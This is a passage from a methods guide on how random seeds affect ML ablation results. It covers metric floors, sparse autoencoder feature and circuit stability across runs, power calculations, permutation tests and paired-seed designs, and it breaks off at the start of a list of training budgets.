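A lucky seed can raise a score less near the floor or ceiling of the scale than in the middle. If retraining with a different seed multiplied a tool's odds of a correct answer by 1.5, a score of 50 percent would rise to 60, but a score of 2 percent would rise only to 3, and a score of 98 percent only to 98.7. The oracles that scored 14 percent on PersonaQA in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment would gain between five and six points.

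Near the floor of a test, the arithmetic that narrows the spread between seeds also shrinks real improvements, so a small spread there does not make a comparison more trustworthy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size did about as well as random guessing on four of their eight accuracy tests. Agreement between seeds on such a test is not evidence that training is stable.

Some metrics instead turn a small change in a model into a large change in its score. This seems to have happened in the Greek study, whose logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that after a change of seed, the share of true statements one model recognised fell from 84.7 to 17.3 percent because it started answering "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two classes did not change. They interpret this as a shift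 in the model's default answer, not a loss of ability.

Averaging carries part of this shift into the overall score. The logic score is the average over the three classes, so a fall of 67.4 points in one class lowers it by 22.5. If the overall score weights logic, mathematics and commonsense equally, it falls by 7.5 points, nearly the whole range between the seeds. The table of runs is consistent with this, since the equally weighted average of mathematics and commonsense was 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6, a range of only 2.4 points.

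AUROC would be less sensitive to this kind of shift, because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. If a new seed made an observer rate every reply slightly more suspicious, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, while accuracy at a fixed cut-off could drop sharply. An activation oracle that answers yes or no has a built-in cut-off, and a seed that makes it answer "yes" more often can change its accuracy without changing what it detects.

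Occasional failures call for different reasoning from ordinary scatter. In a hypothetical recipe, nine runs in ten get the same score and the tenth scores eight points lower. If a team trains two identical arms once each, the chance that exactly one fails is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. The results table then shows an eight-point lead caused only by the seed. Otherwise the two arms tie. The standard deviation for this recipe is 2.4 points, but no two runs would differ by an amount close to that.

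A few extra seeds may not reveal the problem either. Three runs of the imaginary recipe would include no failure 73 percent of the time, in which case the team would conclude that its score hardly varies. One failure in three runs, as in the Greek study, is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1 percent to 91 percent.

Two metrics can also differ in stability on the same set of runs. Liu and Chen repeated their experiments on the larger models with three seeds. Each seed changed the prompt split, the planted pathways and the starting point of the search. For one type of pathway in Qwen2.5-7B, a detector based on how unusual the replaced activations were averaged between 0.20 and 0.46, depending on the seed, while their own detector stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Their detector varied less partly because its scores were near the maximum. But the conclusion that it is better did not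 depend on the seed, because its average was at least 0.26 higher for every model, task and seed on the types of pathway it was designed to catch.

The size of the adapter and the amount of training data probably matter too, but none of these studies varied either one while repeating seeds. The Greek study used about 60,000 examples and found a large swing, while most of the cake models were trained on fewer than 14,000 and hardly varied, although one might expect more data to average out the effects of order. The two projects also differ in their models, tests and training methods, and the learning rate in the Greek study was at least 20 times as high, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly note that they measured their 7.7-point figure on a single configuration of one model family, and that applying it to any other is an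 assumption.

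## How much features and circuits change with the seed

Some claims about training mixtures concern what researchers found inside a model rather than its scores. Suppose a team trains one sparse autoencoder on web text and another on web text plus court rulings. They find a feature for legal citations only in the second and conclude that the rulings produced it. To support that conclusion, they also need to compare two autoencoders trained on the same mixture with different seeds. If many features differ between those two, the legal feature may be due to the seed rather than the rulings.

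If 65 percent of the features in the second dictionary have no counterpart in the first, but 58 percent also have none in a second run on the same mixture, the court rulings can explain only the remaining 7 percentage points.

Claims about a single named feature are harder to support. If a feature has probability p of appearing in any run, whatever the mixture, then a feature found in one run with the rulings will be missing from a single run without them with probability 1 − p, or 50 percent when p is one half. If the team also requires the feature to reappear in a second run with the rulings and to be missing from a second run without them, the probability that it meets all these conditions by chance falls to p(1 − p)², or 12.5 percent. A dictionary of thousands of features would still produce many false leads.

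If the language models were trained on the two mixtures, and the autoencoders were only applied to their activations, the baseline has to include retraining the language model too.

### Matching features between runs

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 500 in one run has no special connection to feature 500 in another. Researchers pair features up by direction instead. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v agree in direction is cosine similarity:

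cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Take two runs with three features each and these similarities:

| | Run 2, feature X | Run 2, feature Y | Run 2, feature Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, feature B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
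| Run 1, feature C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A one-to-one assignment pairs each feature with a different partner so that the total similarity is as large as possible. Here the best assignment is A–X, B–Y and C–Z, with a total of 1.95. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every combination. Pairs then count as the same feature if their similarity passes a threshold, commonly 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Only A–X passes, so the runs share one feature in three. If each feature were matched to its nearest neighbour instead, B would also match X, and the share would be two in three.

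### From 30 percent to 93 percent

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders twice, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on part of one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent.

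One of the unmatched Pythia features closely resembles the invented legal example. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5 percent accuracy which passages activated it. Its assigned partner in the other run, which used exactly the same text, had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters, often in non-English words.

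Paulo and Belrose then extended the Pythia experiment to nine seeds. About 35 percent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, that share would be 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent. Some features must therefore be far more likely to reappear than others.

The reported overlap also depends on the matching rule. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports that more than 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 differed even without the 0.7 threshold. The gap between strict and loose rules can be much wider. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens of activations with references trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the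 encoder and decoder assignments agreed on a partner for 67 percent of features, but only 2 percent also passed the threshold.

With 50 million tokens, that 2 percent rose to 29 percent, while reconstruction had already come close to the reference. The amount of data therefore seems to have a large effect on the features, one that a reconstruction score would miss. But the table of matches has no row for two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how far 29 percent is from the highest match rate that retraining would allow. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. Runs with fresh seeds might then match less often. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study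 that matched features across layers using autoencoders that all shared one seed.

Small dictionaries can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types of reasoning step. They trained it with five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3 percent of features matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886. They attribute the contrast with the 30 percent figure to the small dictionary, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The result is good support for their list of reasoning steps, but about one feature in 15 has no match in a typical comparison, so one new type of step under a second mixture would not alone be evidence of an effect.

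### Which features come back

To find out which features are reproducible, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features. Again only the initial weights changed. They took one run as the reference and gave each of its features a stability score:

stability = (number of other runs with a matching feature) / 95

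A match here means a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with any feature in the other run. A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of features were stable, 10 percent were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

The mean score was about 0.75, so two of these runs would typically disagree on about 4,100 features. That overlap is much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. Because of such differences, a published overlap cannot replace a baseline measured on a team's own set-up.

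Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88 percent accuracy, so a team with only one run could use descriptions to flag features that are likely to be unstable. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity.

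An unstable feature may still belong to something that every run learns. Suppose one run has features along the three axes of ordinary space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Suppose two runs each learn three features at right angles to one another, both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and the highest similarity between a feature in one run and a feature in the other is 2/3. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, no features count as shared, even though any vector that combines one run's features is also a combination of the other's.

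Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied about 60 percent of the total effective dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. But subspaces that large overlap even by chance, because a random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions captures 60 percent of an average direction. The stronger evidence is that the main directions of one run's unstable features described a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did.

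Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset from 100 known features and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, though they caution that crowding may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. When comparing mixtures, a feature that looks new may therefore be a new way of dividing up a region that both autoencoders represent.

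### Circuits found in one model and in many

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that produces some behaviour. Researchers usually find one by measuring how much each connection affects the output on a set of example prompts and keeping the connections with the largest effects. They can get a different circuit even without retraining the model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when the data is resampled, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again in each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561,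 which for two circuits of 20 connections each would mean sharing about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.799.

The settings of the search could matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of the same search found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for choosing a year later than a given one. The circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Their difference in size explains part of this low overlap, since the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. They disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 percent of examples.

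Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. A circuit that passes may still be absent from another training run.

Researchers need to retrain a model to measure how much its features and circuits change with the seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, most of them 50 times and the largest five times. They studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern over a set of prompts in the same layer of every other run, then averaged these similarities.

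In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in models with more layers. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

A similarity of 0.70 between two heads is not comparable with 0.70 between two autoencoder features. Attention weights are never negative, so two heads that both attend mostly to the first token will get a high similarity whatever else they do. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more, which makes a good match easier to find there and may explain some of the dip in the middle layers. They report that the residual stream, the running total to which every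 layer adds its output, is more stable than the heads, but they measured it with a different index that ignores rotations.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text. All six runs learned the task, but the search for the heads responsible picked out a different set in each. In one run it found four heads in the first layer, and switching them off cut accuracy from 84 to 15 percent. In another it found four heads in the last two layers, but switching those off in the first run had almost no effect. A team that had trained these two models on different data mixtures could easily have concluded that the data moved the skill to later layers.

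The two runs were still partly similar. Switching off the four early heads in the second run lowered its accuracy from 53 to 25 percent, about as much as switching off the late heads did. The search had missed this part of the second run's mechanism, so a list of heads can exaggerate the difference between two models. Testing the heads found in each model in the other model is a useful check.

### A control with its own seed

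To test whether a set of heads matters, Xu compares switching it off with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. A seed determines which random heads are chosen, and the main results use only one seed. Xu later repeated one version of this control with eight more seeds on three larger models, without retraining them, using a task in which the model continues a repeated pattern of tokens.

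| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original control | Mean of eight new controls | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

For OLMo 1B, the original control was the median of the nine. For Pythia 1B it was the highest, and with that control alone, removing random heads would have appeared to make the model nine times as accurate. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the jump and found none, and no special explanation is needed. A given seed has a 2/9 chance of being the highest or lowest of nine, so the chance of at least one such extreme across three models is about 53 percent.

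Xu concludes that one seed is adequate when the control has a small effect in the expected direction, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or surprising. That rule catches results like Pythia's 36 percent, but it would miss the wide spread on the same model if the first seed happened to give 4 percent. A couple of extra controls are worth running even when the first looks normal, especially as they require no training.

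### Different descriptions of the same model

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations instead of a complete list of the features the model uses. Barez and colleagues similarly advise presenting features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. On this view, two runs can produce different features without either being wrong, just as both sets of axes in the three-dimensional example describe the same space.

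This is a good answer for someone who uses one dictionary to monitor one model. If a feature reliably detects fraudulent requests, it doesn't matter that another seed would have split the concept in two. But the answer is a poor defence of a claim about mixtures. If two valid dictionaries trained on the same data can contain different features, a feature's absence from one of them is weak evidence about the data, which makes the baseline even more necessary.

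Disagreement between runs also doesn't show that their descriptions are equally good. Méloux and colleagues' two circuits for choosing a later year did have almost the same error. But across their resampled datasets, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 44 percent of examples on average, so many were poor descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the features still got convincing descriptions, but few reappeared across seeds, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that the descriptions had hidden.

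Training on more data can help separate noise from real ambiguity. If runs differ because they have seen too little data, more data should make them more similar, but differences between equally good solutions will remain. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell at first as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8 percent. The remaining instability could come from ambiguity or from training runs that settle on different imperfect solutions.

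Researchers can also use several runs to build one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. A team could build one such dictionary for each mixture and compare them, though each would require several training runs.

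## How many runs a comparison needs

The number of training runs each mixture needs could be three or forty, depending mostly on how much scores vary between runs and how small a difference the team wants to detect.

### False positives, false negatives and power

A false positive is a claim that two recipes differ when they don't, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real difference. The team chooses its false-positive rate, α, usually 5 percent. It calls a gap between two scores significant only if identical recipes would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than 5 percent of experiments. The false-negative rate, β, depends on the true gap, because large gaps are easier to detect. Power is 1 − β, the probability of detecting a true gap of a given size.

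Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example of each error. They trained a simulated robot to run using DDPG, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. In one experiment they ran the same code under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). The p-value is the probability that identical algorithms would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

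They then compared two versions of DDPG that did differ. With five seeds each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). They calculated that this experiment had only a 49 percent chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one they observed. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose a team trains on each of two mixtures n times, and the scores for each mixture have standard deviation σ. Each mixture's mean score has a standard error of σ/√n. Chance affects both means, so the gap between them has a larger standard error, σ√(2/n).

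At the 5 percent level, the gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Call this cutoff z_α/2. If the true gap is Δ, the observed gap will scatter around Δ, so a true gap exactly at the cutoff would be missed half the time. For higher power, Δ has to be above the cutoff by a further z_β standard errors, which is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 1.28 for 90 percent. This gives

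Δ ≥ (z_α/2 + z_β) σ√(2/n)

and therefore

n ≥ 2((z_α/2 + z_β)σ/Δ)².

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their Greek models, using the standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three reseeded runs. The largest effect they had seen in a comparison of single runs was 6.3 points. For 90 percent power to detect an effect of that size, 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² is 10.2, so they needed 11 runs per arm. An effect of 3.2 points required 40 runs per arm, and both numbers were more than they could run.

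Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because Δ is squared. An activation oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 10 hours on one graphics processor, so two arms of 40 runs would take about 800 hours. An oracle's scores may vary much less than the Greek ones did, in which case far fewer runs would be enough.

### Three runs, five runs and the t distribution

The formula treats σ as known, but a team usually has to estimate it from the same few runs. If those runs happen to give similar results, the estimate is too low and an ordinary gap looks significant. The t distribution corrects for this by raising the cutoff, most of all for small samples. In the Greek example, the correction increases the number of runs needed only from 11 to 12, but with three runs per arm it raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to 2.78.

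The table shows the smallest true gap that a t-test detects with 80 percent power. The last two columns give this gap in points for the Greek models and for the cake models, whose rate of stating false facts had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between data orders.

| Runs per arm | Cutoff (standard errors) | Smallest detectable gap | Greek models | Cake models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.07σ | 13.5 points | 6.4 points |
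| 5 | 2.31 | 2.02σ | 8.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.32σ | 5.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 2.02 | 0.91σ | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |

Three runs per arm are enough to detect only differences that are large compared with the noise between runs. Bauer and colleagues used three for most of their oracle recipes, and they measured a gain of 0.030 from new prediction text. With three runs per arm, they would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of that size only if the standard deviation between runs was below 0.010.

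The two arms may also differ in how much their scores vary. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained only on system-prompt questions were more sensitive to the learning rate than oracles trained on the full mixture, so they could also be more sensitive to the seed. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances.

They also tested the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and uses the spread of the resampled means as the margin of error. They took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often each test wrongly reported a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap did so about 10 percent of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5 percent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the bootstrap for most computing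 experiments, but prefers the t distribution for fewer than about eight runs if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The two guides therefore largely agree for the sample sizes common in ablations.

### One run per arm

When each arm has one run, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If scores follow a bell curve, the better recipe gets the lower score with probability

Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

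where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| True gap | Chance that the better recipe loses |
|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 36% |
| 1σ | 24% |
| 2σ | 8% |

When there is no true gap, the two scores still differ by more than σ about 48 percent of the time. On the Greek benchmark, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 4.4 points almost half the time.

The two runs can't show whether this has happened, because they give no estimate of σ, the standard deviation between runs. A team can borrow an estimate from similar experiments, and would then need a lead of at least 2.77σ for significance at the 5 percent level. The observer trained on an even mix of data led by 0.014, which would be significant only if σ were below about 0.005.

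The rise on PersonaQA from about 5 percent to about 14 percent is easier to establish. The 5 percent score comes from a model with no oracle training, so only the 14 percent score varies between training runs. With a single oracle, a nine-point rise would be significant if σ were below 4.6 points, ignoring error from the choice of questions. A σ that small is plausible for a score so near the floor, although nobody has measured it.

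Single runs are more useful for choosing a mixture than for making claims about one. A team that has to pick one of two equally expensive mixtures should pick the one that scored higher, unless it has other information. It will often choose wrongly when the true gap is small, but the loss is then small too. The expected loss is the true gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly, and this product never exceeds about a quarter of σ, or about one point for the Greek models. The higher score would still give the team little basis for telling others that its mixture is better.

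### Estimating the noise from a pilot

Running one recipe several times gives an estimate of σ for the formula, but with only three runs the estimate is very poor. If s is the standard deviation of three normally distributed scores, 2s²/σ² falls between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95 percent of experiments. The 95 percent interval for σ therefore runs from √(2/7.38), or 0.52 times s, to √(2/0.051), or about 6.3 times s.

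The number of runs needed depends on σ², so uncertainty in σ produces proportionally larger uncertainty in the number of runs. For the 6.3-point effect in the Greek study, the ends of the interval for σ correspond to 3 and about 400 runs per arm.

Small pilots also tend to underestimate σ. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a team needs 17 runs per arm to detect a gap of 0.9σ with 80 percent power in a one-sided test. If a five-run pilot underestimates σ by 40 percent, which is not especially unlikely, the team will plan for only seven per arm. Its true power would then be slightly below 50 percent. Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more runs than the formula gives.

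Twenty pilot runs would take more compute than many entire ablations. Pooling the variation within several arms takes less, but assumes that the arms are about equally noisy. Szablewski and colleagues' cake models came in seven groups of three, and each group contributes two degrees of freedom. The total of fourteen narrows the interval for σ to between 0.73 and 1.58 times the estimate. A team that trains many mixtures can therefore get a usable noise estimate by pooling two or three runs of each.

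In *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) suggest adjusting the number of runs as results come in. A research team adds a constant to its observed scores to create an artificial improvement, resamples the original and shifted scores many times, and counts how often a test detects the difference. If the test rarely detects it, the team needs more runs. This method doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, but resampling three scores can only repeat those three values. If the training recipe occasionally fails but didn't in any of the three runs, no resample will contain a failure.

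Occasional failures take many runs to study. Suppose one mixture fails in 10 percent of runs and another in 30 percent. A team would need about 60 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ablations with the usual number of runs can't test a claim that a mixture makes training more reliable unless the difference is very large.

### Exaggerated gains and wrong directions

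An underpowered experiment usually misses the effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, are more concerned with what happens when it finds one. They define two errors that a significant result can contain:

- A **sign error** (Type S) is an estimate in the wrong direction.
- A **magnitude error** (Type M) is an estimate of the wrong size. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

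Three runs per arm on the Greek benchmark would give a standard error of 4.4 × √(2/3), or 3.6 points. If the true gap is also 3.6 points and, for simplicity, σ is known, only an observed gap of 7 points or more in either direction would be significant. Any significant result would therefore be at least about double the size of the true gap. The power is 17 percent. The significant results would average 9 points, an exaggeration ratio of 2.5, and about one in a hundred of them would favour the wrong mixture.

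According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when statistical power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10 percent. At 80 percent power, statistically significant estimates are only 12 percent too large on average.

Their most extreme example is a survey in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, so the result was significant. Other research on sex ratios suggests a true difference far below 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time and exaggerate the difference about 25-fold on average.

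Most single-run ablations don't include a significance test, but choosing a winner inflates the reported gap in a similar way. Suppose one mixture is better by 0.5σ and a team reports whichever scores higher. The reported lead will average 1.2σ, or 2.4 times the true gap, and 36 percent of the time it will favour the worse mixture. With the Greek models' noise, a true advantage of 2.2 points would produce an average reported lead of 5.3 points.

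For the same reason, Gelman and Carlin advise against planning a study around the effect seen in a pilot. Colas and colleagues planned this way in their DDPG example, assuming that the true gap equalled the one from five seeds. It did no harm there, since the gap grew from 1,382 to 1,633 points with ten seeds. But a team that follows up only its most promising pilots should expect most of the gaps to shrink.

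Gelman and Carlin recommend using a plausible range of effects from outside the study. That is difficult for new training mixtures. The obvious source is earlier ablations, but the gains reported there are probably too large if researchers also chose winners from a few runs.

Gelman writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016) that he would not typically use Type M and Type S error calculations himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. A researcher who reports every estimate with its uncertainty avoids most of the exaggeration, but the calculations remain relevant where people filter results, whether by significance or by which arm performed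 better.

### What ten wins in twelve are worth

The full oracle mixture's ten wins in twelve combinations of model and test look like strong evidence, even without repeated runs.

Suppose the full mixture were no better than one particular rival, and each of the twelve comparisons were an independent coin toss. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve tosses, 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 contain ten or more heads, so the probability of at least ten wins would be about 2 percent.

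Tests on the same base model use the same oracle, so chance variation in that oracle's training run affects all their results. Treating these results as separate experiments is a mistake that Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. In one of his examples, a student simulates a million network packets in one run and calculates a standard error as if there had been a million runs.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If the luck in k tests has an average correlation of r, they are worth

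k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent tests. The twelve combinations cover four base models, an average of three tests each. With r = 0.5, three tests are worth 1.5, so twelve are worth six. With r = 1, they are worth only four, one for each base model.

The base models are the safest units to count, because each has its own training runs. If the mixture made no difference, the full mixture would beat a given rival on all four models with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent, so even that result would just miss the usual 5 percent threshold. With a fifth model, the probability of winning on all of them would be 1/32, or about 3 percent.

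Counting wins ignores the size of each lead, though, and the order of the other arms. A lead of nine points is better evidence than a lead of one. If adding datasets made no difference, the scores of the three trained mixtures would come out in rising order by chance one time in six, and would do so in all four models one time in 1,296. Not every curve actually rises, but the results are still stronger evidence than the 1/16 suggests.

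The extra comparison at 400,000 examples is weaker. Karvonen and colleagues ran it only on Qwen3-8B. The more varied mixture did better on most metrics, but all the metrics come from the same two training runs.

### Using the same seeds in both arms

If both arms respond to a seed in the same way, a team can use the same seeds in each and compare the scores pair by pair. A seed that raises both scores by three points then leaves their difference unchanged. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends this design. Write ρ for the correlation between the two arms' scores across seeds. If the arms are equally noisy, the standard error of the gap becomes

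σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 runs per arm in the Greek example would fall to 20.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found much higher correlations in a simulated economy where a government learned to set taxes for 100 households, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's goal. When the goal combined growth and equality, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95 percent interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unpaired gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed leads the government to one of a few broad tax policies, and that the basic income then changes only the details.

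Changing a training mixture may remove most of this correlation, because a shared seed no longer gives both runs the same order of examples. Krishnamachari describes the same problem in simulations, where the random numbers used by two programs that share a generator stop matching as soon as one program draws an extra number. He recommends a separate stream of random numbers for each purpose.

In a mixture experiment, a team could use one random-number stream for the initial weights, another for the order of the examples that both mixtures contain, and a third for inserting the new dataset. The shared examples would then keep their relative order. They would still fall into different batches and arrive when the model had learned different things, so the two mixtures' scores might not be correlated across seeds.

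When the correlation is zero, pairing does not increase the variance, but it does weaken a t-test with few seeds, because the paired test has fewer independent differences from which to estimate the noise. Sharma's statement that pairing loses nothing in this case is therefore true only of the variance. With three seeds, pairing raises the cutoff from 2.78 standard errors to 4.30, and the correlation has to be above about 0.58 before pairing typically narrows the interval. With five seeds, it has to be above about 0.31. If the correlation is negative, pairing is worse than not pairing at any number of seeds.

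A few pairs also can't show whether the correlation is high enough. Bauer and colleagues used the same three seeds for their baseline and their two data changes, so they could calculate the correlation, but with three pairs even 0.99 is not statistically significant. A team that plans to analyse its runs in pairs should use more than three seeds or have evidence of the correlation from similar experiments.

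### Fifteen runs with shuffled labels

A permutation test doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve or require an estimate of σ. If two recipes are equivalent, every way of assigning their labels to the runs was equally likely. The researcher calculates the gap between the recipes for each assignment and counts how many of these gaps are at least as large as the observed one.

With one run per arm, there are only two ways to assign the runs to the arms, so the p-value can never be below 0.5. Three runs per arm give 20 assignments. Even if all three runs in one arm beat all three in the other, the p-value is 1/20 when the researcher predicted the direction of the gap and 1/10 when a gap in either direction counts. Four runs per arm give 70 assignments, so the p-value for a gap in either direction can be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

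Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this test on the only accuracy effect that held up in their seed check. Six of their models had trained only on worked reasoning examples, and nine others had then continued training on a mixture that also contained ordinary conversations and instructions without reasoning. The 6.3-point gap came from comparing one model from each group. Across all fifteen, the reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the others 66.7, and the reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairs.

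There are 5,005 ways to choose six runs out of fifteen. The reported p-value of 0.0008 means four of them give a gap at least as large as the observed gap. Without the test questions that overlapped with the training data, the gap was 5.3 points and the p-value was 0.016.

These p-values are valid only if the labels were interchangeable. But the fifteen models were left over from months of development and had trained on different versions of the corpus. If the reasoning-only models had more often used the better versions, the benefit of the corpus would look like a benefit of the recipe. To control for this, Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled the labels only among models that shared a corpus version. Just three versions had models of both kinds, which left 16 possible assignments. The real assignment ranked second, which gave a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. Ranking first would still have given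 0.0625, so this stricter test had almost no chance of settling the question.

The result also comes from one base model. On another, Gpt-OSS-20B, the order was reversed, with reasoning-only training at 62.5 and the other recipe at 68.1. Each recipe had only one run, and the 5.6-point gap is smaller than the range between seeds on the first model.

A planned experiment could have provided a much better test with twelve runs instead of fifteen, by training two models of each kind on each of three corpus versions. Shuffling the labels within each version would then have given 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 assignments, so the p-value could have been as low as 0.005.

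## What is held equal between two mixtures

Budget matching means holding a resource, such as the number of training tokens, equal across arms. If one arm trains on twice as many tokens as the other in every run, forty seeds will give a precise estimate of the combined effect of the mixture and the longer training, but won't separate the two. Researchers have to choose which resource to match, because two mixtures can rarely be matched on every resource at once.

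### Six budgets

- **Examples:** how many training examples the model sees, counting repeats.
- **Tokens:** how much text those examples contain.
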